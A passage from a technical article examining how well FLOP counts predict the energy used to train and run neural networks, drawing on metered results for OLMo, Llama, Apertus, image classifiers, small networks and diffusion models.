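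A chip may not be able to reach even the correct peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, compares its training speed with both the H100's rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an achievable maximum of 794.5 trillion for matrix multiplication. Its runs averaged 558 trillion, which is 56% of the rated peak and 70% of the achievable maximum.

### What moves utilisation

A utilisation of 56% is high. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on B300 GPUs, a much newer chip with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. This is about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, fewer than the 558 trillion that *Deep Ignorance* reported for an H100. The two projects also trained different models, but judging by rated peaks alone, one would expect the B300 to be more than twice as fast as the H100.

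Large runs lose time to communication. The chips divide the batch or the model among themselves and exchange gradients and intermediate results at every step. Well-designed software sends data while the chips compute, but the chips sit idle when an exchange takes longer than the computation. Runs also lose time to interruptions. In the Beam run, training was slower for a while after each restart, which lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18% and so raised the chip time per token by about 17%.

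Software can greatly change utilisation without changing the model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that one epoch of reinforcement learning first took 14 days on nine machines. After the developers added continuous batching and updates during generation, an epoch took seven days on five machines. This reduced the total from 126 machine-days to 35 for a model with the same number of parameters.

Number format affects both the peak and the utilisation. Most language-model training uses BF16, which takes two bytes per number. FP4 takes half a byte, and chips can process it faster. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides by the BF16 peak when it reports utilisation for FP4 training. It describes the result as a measure of effective training speed, which does not show how busy the FP4 units are. This utilisation figure can be used in the energy formula as long as R is also the BF16 peak.

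### Power, host machines and cooling

When utilisation falls, power falls much less. Morrison and colleagues measured 620 to 649 watts per GPU during pretraining of the Olmo 3 models, or about 90% of the H100's maximum, while utilisation, calculated from 6ND and the chip-hours, was about 30%. A chip that is mostly fetching data or running small operations can draw nearly as much power as one doing arithmetic at full speed, so halving the utilisation can nearly double the energy per FLOP.

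Morrison and colleagues found in their 2025 accounting of the earlier OLMo models that power dropped from over 600 watts to just over 100 whenever training paused to save a checkpoint. If a chip spends 10% of its time in such pauses, its average utilisation falls by a tenth, but its energy per FLOP rises by only about 2%. The formula gives this result only if P is also averaged over the whole run. Using average utilisation with the power drawn during active training would overstate the energy by 9%.

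Power also varies between stages of training. In Olmo 3, preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, drew only 272 to 361 watts per GPU.

Developers who don't measure power usually assume that the chip draws its rated power. That is roughly right for a busy pretraining run, but less so for a project with many kinds of job. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024), a paper on legal language models, tracked the energy of every job the project ran on a French supercomputer. The total, including debugging and fine-tuning, was 65,480 kWh over about 160,000 chip-hours, an average of about 409 watts per chip. The chip, AMD's MI250X, is rated at 560 watts, so assuming rated power would have overstated the energy by 37%. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) assumes 560 watts for the same chip and calls it a theoretical upper bound.

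The server's other components, such as ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment, can add more to the total than any uncertainty in chip power. Morrison and colleagues used an estimate from Epoch AI that the computing equipment as a whole draws 1.74 times as much power as the GPUs alone. Multiplying this by their PUE of 1.2 gives a combined factor of 2.09, so more than half of the energy they report for Olmo 3 comes from these multipliers rather than from measurement. Their 2025 accounting multiplied GPU power by PUE alone, so the two sets of totals are not directly comparable.

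The power a host machine adds per GPU depends on how many GPUs it has. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026), on a family of Arabic language models, describes machines with two 280-watt processors and either four or eight A100s. The processors add 140 watts per GPU with four GPUs and 70 with eight. The paper estimates 10.7 MWh for 16,800 GPU-hours of early experiments on the four-GPU machines, but its own power ratings and PUE give 12.2 MWh for those machines and 10.7 MWh for the eight-GPU ones.

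PUE varies less than utilisation. It was 1.04 at the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, 1.12 and up to 1.2 at the two sites that trained the OLMo models, 1.35 at the supercomputer used for Noor's experiments and 1.5 at the data centre that trained its larger models. The highest of these values is 44% above the lowest. PUE cancels out in a comparison of models in the same data centre.

### The energy of moving data

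Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory, explains much of why one network uses a chip better than another. Utilisation and average power describe how a run went but don't explain this difference. A chip can multiply numbers only as fast as memory delivers them. If the intensity is low, the arithmetic units sit idle, and the energy for moving data is spread over few operations.

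*Pagoda* measured these costs on the Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer meant for use in the field. Its energy model has three terms:

energy = 3.86 picojoules × FLOP + 141 picojoules × bytes + 17.9 watts × running time

The last term is the device's idle power. Moving one byte takes 36.6 times as much energy as one FLOP, so moving an ordinary four-byte number takes about as much energy as 146 FLOP.

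Arithmetic and memory access can overlap, so the running time is the longer of the two. The fastest speeds measured in the study were 14.7 trillion FLOP/s for arithmetic and 164 billion bytes per second for memory access. At these speeds, the two take equal time when a network performs 89.4 FLOP per byte accessed, so memory limits the speed of any network that performs fewer. A rough conversion from NVIDIA's specifications gives a peak of 42 trillion FLOP/s, almost three times the measured peak, so a rated-efficiency formula would be far too optimistic here even for plain matrix multiplication.

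#### Batch size

A single layer shows why energy per operation depends on batch size. The layer from the earlier derivation joins 1,024 inputs to 4,096 outputs. For a batch of B examples, the forward pass takes 2 × B × 4,194,304 FLOP. If each number takes four bytes and the chip moves it only once, the chip reads 4 × 4,194,304 bytes of weights and moves 4 × B × (1,024 + 4,096) bytes of inputs and outputs. Putting these into the Jetson energy model gives:

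| Examples per batch | FLOP per byte | What limits speed | Picojoules per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Memory | 505 |
| 16 | 7.8 | Memory | 36 |
| 512 | 158 | Arithmetic | 6.0 |

Increasing the batch from 1 example to 512 cuts energy per FLOP by a factor of about 84, although the layer's parameters and operations per example stay the same. The chip uses each weight it fetches for 512 multiply-adds instead of one. The benefit levels off once inputs and outputs account for most of the traffic, because those grow with the batch.

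The *Pagoda* measurements follow the same pattern. When the batch grew from 1 to 64 examples, a small LSTM became about 17 times as energy-efficient at inference, but YOLOv8n, a network that finds objects in images, improved by only 55%. At a batch of one, weights made up 87% of the LSTM's memory traffic and only 2% of YOLO's, so reusing weights could do little to improve YOLO's efficiency.

Energy efficiency also varies widely between networks. At a batch size of one, the LSTM achieved 0.6 billion FLOP per joule and the large version of the language model BERT achieved 22.5 billion. Using a single value of energy per FLOP for both networks could therefore give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of up to 38, even on the same chip. Both networks used several times more energy than the energy model predicts, because real programs also lose efficiency in ways it leaves out.

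#### Which networks memory limits in training

*Pagoda* then applied the model to training five networks in batches of 16. Memory limited the speed of all five. The chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, but the energy used for each adds to the total. The study calculates that arithmetic and data movement use equal energy at 39.8 FLOP per byte, compared with 89.4 for equal time.

BERT and the image classifier ResNet-18 fell between these two values, so memory access took most of their time but arithmetic used most of their energy. MobileNetV3, the LSTM and YOLO fell below both, so memory access dominated both time and energy. According to a heading in the paper, arithmetic dominated the energy of three networks, but the text names only two.

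These results are preliminary. The study assumes that training triples the bytes as well as the FLOP, so the intensity is the same as for inference. YOLO also slightly exceeded the energy model's supposed upper limit, and the authors could not explain why. It is still clear enough that a FLOP count is a better guide to energy for BERT and ResNet-18 than for the other three.

#### Smaller numbers and slower clocks

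Using two bytes per number instead of four halves the memory traffic and doubles the arithmetic intensity. On the Jetson, it also raised the peak speed by a factor of 2.24, so the intensity at which arithmetic becomes the limit rose from 89 to 208 FLOP per byte. ResNet-50, a larger version of the classifier, ran inference only 1.5 times as fast with two-byte numbers as with four-byte ones, and memory still limited it. Halving the size of the numbers therefore changes energy per FLOP by an amount that depends on the network.

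Energy use also depends on clock speed. The Jetson's default mode runs everything at top speed, but across the 96 modes tested, the GPU usually needed the least energy per FLOP at 0.7 GHz, about half its maximum. For MobileNet inference, lowering the GPU clock from 1.3 to 0.3 GHz cut energy by 15% and slowed the network by less than 1%, because memory was already limiting its speed. The same change slowed ResNet-50 by 24% and cut its energy by only 5%.

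#### SqueezeNet and AlexNet

A network with fewer weights does not necessarily use less energy. Yang, Chen and Sze (2017), in *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks Using Energy-Aware Pruning*, compared the image classifiers AlexNet and SqueezeNet. SqueezeNet has about one-fiftieth as many weights but did not use less energy, because it still had to compute and move large intermediate results, which a weight count leaves out. The energy figures came from a hardware model and covered only inference, so the comparison is a reason for caution about using weight count as a proxy for energy, but it provides little evidence about training runs.

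### The estimate applied to large language models

The estimate works well for pretraining a large language model because the large matrices and many tokens per batch make arithmetic intensity high. Generating text one token at a time has low arithmetic intensity, so the estimate fits it poorly. In a test with the improved reinforcement-learning system for Olmo 3, the machine that generated answers used about 1% of its peak arithmetic speed but 43% of its peak memory bandwidth.

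Testing the whole estimate requires the parameter count, token count and energy use of the same training run. Older reports often lack one of these. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) lists 433 MWh for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and 324 MWh for OPT, which has 175 billion. The parameter counts are too close to explain why OPT used about a quarter less energy, and the list omits token counts, which might explain it.

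The following runs have figures for parameters, tokens and energy. The parameter counts include only the parameters used for each token, and the energy figures include PUE except for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. Token counts for the OLMo and Llama models come from Morrison and colleagues, as do most of the energy figures.

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Chip-hours | Energy (MWh) | Source of the power figure |
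|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | Not reported | 30 | Metered GPUs |
| OLMoE | 1 of 7 | 5 | Not reported | 54 | Metered GPUs |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 | 4 | Not reported | 157 | Metered GPUs |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13 | 5.6 | Not reported | 230–288 | Metered GPUs |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 | 6 | 234,475 | 304 | Metered GPUs, estimated hosts |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 | 6 | 1,050,287 | 1,423 | Metered GPUs, estimated hosts |
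| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 15 | Not reported | 1,124 | Rated GPU power |
| Noor 13B | 13 | 0.15 | Not reported | 23 | Apparently rated power, including hosts |
| Apertus 70B | 70 | 15 | About 6 million | 5,000 | Assumed 560 watts per module |

"Metered" here means only that the Allen Institute logged the GPU power of one machine many times a second and multiplied the average by the number of machines.

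#### One row in full

For Olmo 3 32B, 6ND is 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion, or 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP. The 1,050,287 chip-hours are 3.78 billion chip-seconds, so each chip did about 305 trillion FLOP/s. That is 31% of the H100's rated peak. Each GPU drew 649 watts on average, and the factors of 1.74 for the host and 1.2 for PUE raise this to 1,355 watts. The formula then gives

1.15 × 10^24 × 1,355 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.31) ≈ 5.1 × 10^12 joules,

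or 1,423 MWh, which is 4.4 picojoules per FLOP.

The match with the reported energy does not test the formula, because the utilisation came from the reported chip-hours. Someone estimating the energy in advance would have had to guess the utilisation, and a guess of 40% would have given about 1,100 MWh, which is 23% too low. The rated-efficiency formula gives 227 MWh for an H100, which is too low by a factor of 6.3. Low utilisation accounts for a factor of 3.2, the host for 1.74 and PUE for 1.2, while the chip's below-maximum power offsets 7%.

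#### How far the rows disagree

The next table divides each energy by 6ND. Where possible, the last column excludes PUE overhead and the host machines' energy, so that it compares the chips alone.

| Model | 6ND (10^21 FLOP) | Picojoules per FLOP, as reported | Picojoules per FLOP, chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 18 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| OLMoE | 30 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 168 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
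| OLMo 2 13B | 437 | 1.9–2.4 | 1.7–2.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 252 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1,152 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Noor 13B | 11.7 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 6,300 | 2.9 | Not separable |

Reported energy per FLOP varies by a factor of three to four, partly because of differences in accounting. The Olmo 3 models look less efficient than OLMo 2 only because the Olmo 3 totals include the host machines.

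The chips alone used between 1.7 and 2.8 picojoules per operation to train the four dense OLMo models with at least 7 billion parameters. All four were trained on H100s with metered power, so this is the most favourable case for the fourth premise. A single value of 2.2 picojoules would estimate each to within about 30%, but would underestimate OLMo 1B by more than half.

The published inputs are not always consistent. For OLMo 2 13B, Morrison and colleagues (2025) give 230 MWh, while the model's own report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives 257 MWh for the GPUs alone, or 288 MWh after applying its PUE of 1.12. Both papers report 101 tonnes of CO₂, which fits the 288 MWh figure. There is a similar gap for the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. *OLMo* (2024) gives 239 MWh for the runs and describes the figure as including a PUE of 1.1, but the later accounting lists 149 and 114 MWh, for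 a total of 263 MWh, which is 10% higher.

The GPU-hours and energy reported for Apertus don't match either. *Apertus* (2025) reports about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run and 5 GWh, which would mean 833 watts per module, above the 660-watt limit its operators had set. The 5 GWh fits the report's estimate that training could realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. At 560 watts, the 6 million hours come to 3.4 GWh, or 1.9 picojoules per FLOP instead of 2.9. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses the same 560 watts for further training of the models, and its figures of roughly 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 GWh are consistent.

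Rounded model sizes and token counts add further error. This error is largest for the smallest models, since a model described as having 1 billion parameters may have 20% more.

#### Active parameters and small models

Results from the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE support counting only active parameters. In the same data centre, OLMoE used 10.8 MWh per trillion tokens and OLMo 1B used 10. Morrison and colleagues attribute the small difference mainly to routing tokens to experts. Counting all 7 billion of OLMoE's parameters would have predicted seven times the energy of OLMo 1B. It would also imply that the chips used only 0.8 picojoules per FLOP. At 600 watts, that requires nearly 80% utilisation, close to the fastest matrix multiplication achievable on an H100.

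Energy does not stay proportional to 6ND even within one family. The Allen Institute also trained five small OLMo models on 1.7 trillion tokens each:

| Parameters (million) | Energy (MWh) | Picojoules per FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 14 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 150 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 300 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 700 | 8 | 4.0 |

The largest model has 35 times as many parameters as the smallest but used only ten times as much energy. This is probably in part because attention and the output table, which 6ND can leave out, make up more of the work in small models, and because the chip runs less efficiently on small matrices. The estimate still ranks the models correctly by energy, and energy roughly doubled between 150 and 300 million parameters, as it predicts.

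Operation counts can fail to rank models from different developers correctly by energy use. By 6ND, Llama 3.1 8B needed 38% fewer operations than Olmo 3 32B, but its reported GPU energy is higher, at 1,022 MWh against 681 MWh. The Llama figure assumes that the chips drew their rated power, but this explains little of the difference, because the Olmo 3 chips drew 93% of theirs. At 700 watts per chip, Llama's energy corresponds to 1.46 million chip-hours and a utilisation of about 14%. Either Llama's training ran much less efficiently than Olmo 3's, or its reported hours cover more than the passes that 6ND counts.

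## Metered training runs of different architectures

Comparing Llama with Olmo mixes the effect of architecture with the effects of hardware, software and accounting. A cleaner test is to train different architectures on the same data and machine and meter every run. Cortes and colleagues did this with seven image classifiers, running each for 400,000 full passes on two P100 GPUs, chips from 2016.

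| Model | Parameters (million) | Forward FLOP per image (billion) | Energy (kWh) | Time (hours) | Average power (watts) | Picojoules per training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.5 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 1.1 | 128 | 3,640 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5 | 0.433 | 0.287 | 1.6 | 185 | 1,990 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 0.772 | 0.457 | 2.2 | 209 | 1,780 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 7.8 | 1.139 | 0.611 | 3.0 | 207 | 1,610 |
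| ViT-B/32 | 88.2 | 8.727 | 0.833 | 2.8 | 302 | 286 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 28.6 | 8.911 | 2.579 | 10.6 | 242 | 868 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 33.701 | 3.026 | 9.1 | 333 | 269 |

The last two columns follow from the others if a full pass counts as three forward passes. The last column would be constant if the fourth premise held, but MobileNetV3-Small used 13.5 times as much energy per FLOP as ViT-B/16. The GPUs did 1/35 as many operations per second on MobileNetV3-Small but still drew 38% as much power.

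Even the lowest value is about a hundred times the two to three picojoules that H100s used for large language models. The P100 is an old chip, and it ran far below its rated speed here. On ViT-B/16, the two P100s together did 1.2 trillion FLOP/s, though each can do roughly 10 trillion with 32-bit numbers.

Uncounted passes may explain part of the gap. Cortes and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images, but not how often they evaluated the models on it. Evaluating after every epoch would have added two million forward passes to the 400,000 full passes of training, which are equivalent to 1.2 million forward passes. Every value in the last column would then fall by about 62%, for example from 3,640 to about 1,360 and from 269 to about 100, and the ratios between models would stay the same.

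### Three pairs

Multiplying parameters by image passes puts 18 of the 21 possible pairs of models in the right order. The table shows the other three, with each prediction and the metered result as a ratio:

| Pair | Predicted from parameters | Predicted from FLOP | Metered energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 ÷ ConvNeXt-Tiny | 3.09 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 ÷ ViT-B/32 | 0.98 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| EfficientNet-B0 ÷ MobileNetV3-Large | 0.96 | 1.78 | 1.59 |

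ConvNeXt-Tiny took 3.9 times as long to train as ViT-B/32 and drew 80% as much power, so it used about 3.1 times as much energy. Estimating this energy ratio from parameter counts gives an error of a factor of 9.6. Estimating it from FLOP counts still gives an error of a factor of three.

Counting FLOP corrects the comparison between the two vision transformers. They have nearly the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/16 cuts each image into four times as many patches as the other. Their FLOP ratio is within 6% of the metered energy ratio, and counting one pass per token instead of one per image would have worked about as well. FLOP counts also rank EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3-Large correctly and overstate the difference by only 12%.

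Cortes and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt-Tiny's poor result to its depthwise convolutions, in which each filter covers a single channel. In an ordinary layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, the chip uses each input number in up to 576 multiply-adds. In a depthwise layer with 7 × 7 filters, it uses each input number in at most 49, so arithmetic intensity is low and the chip is idle while data arrives from memory. The explanation is plausible, but Cortes and colleagues did not measure memory traffic. They cite a test on the newer A100, where ConvNeXt-Tiny trained at only 60% of the speed of ResNet-50, a classifier with similar FLOP.

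They also expect the penalty to be smaller on newer GPUs, because the P100 has slow memory. This is doubtful, because the penalty depends on the speed of memory relative to arithmetic, and arithmetic sped up more than memory did between the P100 and the A100.

The accuracy figures from this experiment are less useful. The five convolutional networks ranked the correct class in their top five for 94.8–97.2% of images, while the transformers did so for 30% and 41%. Ten training images per class are far too few for a network to reach 97% from scratch, so the convolutional networks probably started from weights already trained on ImageNet. Starting weights don't change the energy or time a full pass takes, so those measurements are still usable if every layer was trained.

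### What a correlation of 0.85 leaves open

Cortes and colleagues report a linear correlation of 0.85 between FLOP and energy, and call FLOP a robust but imperfect predictor. The largest model, ViT-B/16, contributes about two thirds of the covariance. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.79.

FLOP can correlate strongly with energy and still rank two architectures in the wrong order, even when their energy use differs greatly. Suppose ConvNeXt-Tiny needed 3% fewer FLOP but its energy use stayed the same. It would then need slightly fewer FLOP than ViT-B/32 while using three times as much energy, and the correlation would still round to 0.85.

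Rank correlation, which compares only the two orderings, has the same weakness. The rank correlation between parameter count and energy is 0.86 for these seven models, although parameter count puts three pairs in the wrong order. Most of the other pairs are easy to order, such as a phone-sized network and a large transformer, but someone choosing between two designs is usually comparing a harder pair.

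FLOP's perfect ranking also depends on metering only the GPUs. ConvNeXt-Tiny's GPUs used 0.447 kWh less than ViT-B/16's but ran for 94 minutes longer. If the rest of the machine drew more than about 286 watts, ConvNeXt-Tiny used more energy in total, despite needing only a quarter of the FLOP. That draw is realistic for a server, since the machines without GPUs in *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks* drew 220 to 388 watts when idle.

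### Forty thousand small networks

That study, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is far larger. Its dataset, BUTTER-E, covers 63,527 training runs according to the abstract. The analysis starts from 41,129 and keeps 40,223 after removing runs with missing power readings or implausible running times. All the networks are fully connected, like the rent network, so each weight is used in exactly one multiply-add per forward pass. They have between 32 and 33.6 million parameters, two to 20 layers and eight shapes, such as equal layers or layers that narrow towards the output. The laboratory trained them on 13 datasets, using CPUs for some runs and pairs of V100 GPUs for others, and measured the whole machine's power draw once a minute.

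Energy per epoch rose linearly with the number of training examples, so multiplying by the number of passes works, but multiplying by the parameter count does not work for small networks. On the GPUs, energy per example hardly rose as the parameter count grew more than 30,000-fold, to about a million, and then rose roughly in proportion to the parameter count. On CPUs, energy rose slowly at first and became linear at about the same size. Plotting energy against FLOP instead of parameter count gave nearly the same curves.

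The paper attributes much of this to cache, the small, fast memory on the chip. The V100's second-level cache holds 6 MiB, or about 1.6 million four-byte numbers, which is close to where the curve bends. Once the parameters and their gradients no longer fit, the chip has to fetch them from main memory in every pass. The evidence for this exact threshold is limited, because each network size tested was double the previous one. Fixed overhead would also produce a flat stretch. The GPU machines drew at least 374 watts when idle, and starting each operation takes time however few numbers it involves.

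The study's energy model, which also counts memory access and fixed overheads, matched the GPU runs to within 2.7% on average and the processor runs to within 20%. The published coefficients are less trustworthy. One is a fixed 3,080 joules per pass on the GPUs, but the median measured energy use was 9.47 millijoules per example, or about 2.4 joules for a batch of 256, so the units are probably wrong.

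Among these networks, the smallest one that could do a task rarely took the least energy to train. Larger networks needed somewhat fewer epochs to reach a given error, and below the cache threshold their extra parameters added almost no energy use. For nearly every combination of dataset, shape and depth, the size that used the least energy was within a factor of two of the size at which the data for a pass no longer fit in one of the caches. Choosing by FLOP count would have led to a much smaller network.

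### Fewer operations, more energy

Xu, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Efficiency of Training Neural Network Architectures*, found a case in which FLOP gave the wrong order. They adapted three pretrained image classifiers to two datasets of small images, keeping the convolutional layers frozen and training new final layers. A wattmeter on the power supply recorded the energy of the whole machine, which had eight V100 GPUs:

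| Dataset | Network | Total parameters (million) | Forward FLOP per batch (billion) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG16 | 33.6 | 46.3 | 2.25 |
| | VGG19 | 38.9 | 58.6 | 2.54 |
| | ResNet50 | 73.9 | 16.3 | 3.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 33.6 | 21.3 | 1.48 |
| | VGG19 | 38.9 | 26.7 | 1.73 |
| | ResNet50 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 1.70 |

The paper describes its FLOP counts as those needed to train the model, but they fit the forward pass of one batch of 32 images. For example, VGG16's new layers have 18.9 million parameters, and 2 × 18.9 million × 32 gives the 1.21 billion FLOP listed for those layers.

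A fair count of training operations should include one forward pass for the frozen layers and three times the forward pass for the new ones. By that count, ResNet50 needed 47% as many operations as VGG16 on MNIST but used 35% more energy. On CIFAR-10, it needed 42% as many operations but used 15% more energy.

Ranking the models by total parameters works better here. It misorders only VGG19 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, whose energy use differed by 2%. This better match is probably a coincidence. Xu and colleagues suggest that energy depends on the number of trainable parameters, but VGG19 used 13–17% more energy than VGG16 with the same number of them. The number of layers (16, 19 and 50) explains the results about as well as total parameters do. A GPU has to process layers in sequence, and images 32 to 48 pixels wide require little computation in each layer.

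The choice of machine affected energy use more than the choice of network. The same experiments also ran on a rented cloud machine with a single P100. CodeCarbon, a program that estimates energy from the power readings of the components, gave about 0.09 kWh for adapting VGG16 to MNIST on that machine and 1.21 kWh on the eight-GPU machine. The idle GPUs probably account for much of the difference.

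CodeCarbon's totals on the eight-GPU machine were 42–46% below the wattmeter's, partly because the wattmeter measured components that CodeCarbon does not. The two methods still ranked the six runs almost identically, so CodeCarbon was good enough for comparing networks on one machine but not for measuring their energy use in kilowatt-hours.

Audio models show a similar pattern. *Performance and energy balance* (2023) analysed entries to DCASE 2023, a competition in recognising everyday sounds, and expressed each system's energy relative to a common baseline. Some systems with 5 million parameters took more energy to train than systems with 100 million. Multiply-adds correlated with training energy only slightly better than parameters did. Competitors design both their networks and their training, so differences in the number of passes may explain some of this.

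### Small networks at inference

Several papers from 2026 test the same proxies at inference, which involves only the forward pass. Their results are relevant to the fourth premise but do not cover the backward pass or the weight update.

In *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, an automated search tried 200 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Inference energy had a correlation of −0.12 with parameter count, 0.26 with FLOP and 0.79 with running time. The paper suggests that the smaller networks left much of the GPU, an A100, unused.

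Their list of the seven best compromises between accuracy and energy supports this. The most accurate network takes 85.6 million multiply-adds per image. Another, with a single layer of 16 filters, works out to about 0.6 million. The smaller network does about 1/140 of the arithmetic but used only 7% less energy per image at inference. Operation counts can't predict energy use when nearly all the energy goes to keeping the machine running.

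Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, studied small language models that imitate a larger one on two programming tasks. They metered inference 20 times per model. For predicting security flaws, FLOP and inference energy were clearly associated (p = 6 × 10⁻⁷). For detecting duplicated code, they were not (p = 0.16). Both tasks produced striking exceptions:

| Task (inference) | Model | FLOP (billion) | Energy (joules) |
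|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated code | A | 0.20 | 8,001 |
| | B | 2.4 | 4,423 |
| Security flaws | C | 1.16 | 41,122 |
| | D | 5.27 | 11,945 |

In the duplicated-code task, the number of attention heads was a better guide to energy use than FLOP. When the automated search that designs these models was changed to minimise predicted energy instead of FLOP, the median inference energy for duplicated code fell from 5,356 to 3,605 joules, although the median FLOP rose from 0.79 to 0.98 billion. For security flaws, where FLOP had been a reasonable guide, the change brought no significant improvement.

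### Equal FLOP, unequal time

Some of these differences arise in individual layers. Barba Roque and Cruz timed the forward pass of convolutional layers on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU. They did not measure energy or test training, but a chip that takes longer to do the same operations usually uses more energy.

One test enlarged the filters and shrank the image to keep the number of FLOP the same. The forward pass generally became slower, because a GPU can process many positions of an image in parallel more easily than the parts of one large filter. But with 150 channels, the time dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds once the filters were wider than 19 pixels. The paper suggests that NVIDIA's software may switch between several methods of convolution.

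Small changes in a layer's size also had large effects on running time. The time rose in jumps as the number of output channels grew, for instance at 257, 385 and 513 channels. Layers whose channel count was a multiple of four ran 17–20% faster than their neighbours. FLOP counts don't reflect these jumps, since adding one channel to a layer of 256 raises its FLOP by only 0.4%.

The earlier study that they replicated had proposed a correction:

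time ∝ FLOP × ((S_K + β(S − S_K)) ÷ S)^γ

Here S is the number of positions in the image, S_K is a value that grows slowly with filter size, and β and γ come from measurements on the given chip. Because β is small (about 0.01), the factor falls as the image grows, reflecting that work on larger images is easier to run in parallel. On the RTX 4090, the formula was accurate to 2–13% of the measured range in one experiment, but it mostly gave times that were far too short, with errors of up to 82%. It ignores the number of channels, which mattered a great deal on this GPU. The replication is an imperfect test because the original timing code and the data behind the fit had not been published.

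### Image generators

FLOP can also predict energy well across architectures and chips. Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, metered inference in four image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, each of which takes a forward pass through a large network. Three of the four models are transformers with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and the fourth, Stable Diffusion 2, is a mainly convolutional network with 865 million.

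One study fitted inference energy as a power of FLOP, with correction factors for number format, type of GPU and image resolution. On an A100, the exponents for the three transformers were 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 would mean that energy is proportional to FLOP. Formulas fitted to two of these models also predicted the third well. Formulas fitted to the transformers ranked Stable Diffusion 2 settings well by inference energy, with correlations above 0.9, but predicted the energy values less precisely.

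This is the best evidence for using FLOP to estimate energy, but part of it is weaker than it looks. The experiments varied the number of steps from 10 to 50 and the number of prompts from 25 to 100. Raising either number only repeats the same computation, so energy was bound to rise almost in proportion. The tests on a model that was not used to fit the formula are more informative.

The estimates also depend heavily on the correction factors. Switching from two-byte to four-byte numbers raised inference energy about sevenfold for the same number of FLOP, and an A6000 used 36–57% more energy than an A100. For Qwen-Image, the largest model, the most demanding two-byte setting required about 170 times as many FLOP as the least demanding, according to the paper's formulas, but used only 70 times as much energy. Estimates based on FLOP alone were too low for small images, probably because memory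 access and fixed overhead matter more there.

The paper also subtracts the GPU's idle power and leaves out the rest of the machine. That is reasonable for studying the energy used by computation, but it excludes the consumption that made FLOP a poor guide in the studies of small networks.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Stage | Networks | How well FLOP predicted energy |
|---|---|---|---|
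| Cortes and colleagues | Training | Seven classifiers from four families | Right order, ratios wrong by up to 13.5 times |
| *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks* | Training | Small fully connected networks | Hardly at all below a million parameters, roughly linear above |
| Xu and colleagues | Training | Three classifiers with frozen layers | Wrong order |
| *Performance and energy balance* | Training | Competition entries for sound recognition | Slightly better than parameters |
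| *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* | Inference | Small convolutional networks | Correlation of 0.26 |
| Barba Roque and colleagues | Inference | Small language models for code | Associated in one task out of two |
| Iyengar and colleagues | Inference | Four large image generators | Nearly proportional, after corrections |

Some of the disagreement is statistical. Suppose that energy equals FLOP times a factor that varies at random between models. If the logarithm of FLOP has standard deviation s and the logarithm of the factor has standard deviation σ, the correlation between the logarithms of FLOP and energy is

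r = s ÷ √(s² + σ²)

If the ratio of energy to FLOP is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, σ = ln 2. The correlation r is then 0.96 when FLOP typically vary tenfold around their average, but 0.50 when they typically vary by a factor of only 1.5. FLOP predict a single model's energy equally poorly in both cases, so correlations from studies with different ranges of model size are not comparable.

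FLOP counts usually predict relative energy use better when the models belong to the same family, because they use the same kinds of operation. In the experiment by Cortes and colleagues, EfficientNet-B1 should have used 48% more energy than B0 based on FLOP, and it used 34% more. For the two vision transformers, the error was 6%. But the larger MobileNetV3 needed 3.8 times the FLOP of the smaller one and used only 2.1 times the energy, so predictions can be poor even within a family when the networks are too small to keep the chip fully busy.

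The chip's bottleneck explains more of the pattern. Large image generators keep the arithmetic units busy, so more operations take more time and energy. Depthwise convolutions leave those units idle while data arrives from memory, and very small networks leave them idle until the next task arrives. Pretraining a large language model resembles training a large image generator, which is why energy per FLOP varied much less among the larger OLMo models than among these seven classifiers.

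## Other ways to estimate training energy

An operation count cannot show how busy the chips were or how much power they drew. The alternatives need more information, and each replaces the fourth premise, that every operation costs the same energy, with a different assumption:

| Method | Information needed | Assumption in place of premise 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours times rated power | Type of chip and total chip-hours | Chips draw a known, constant power |
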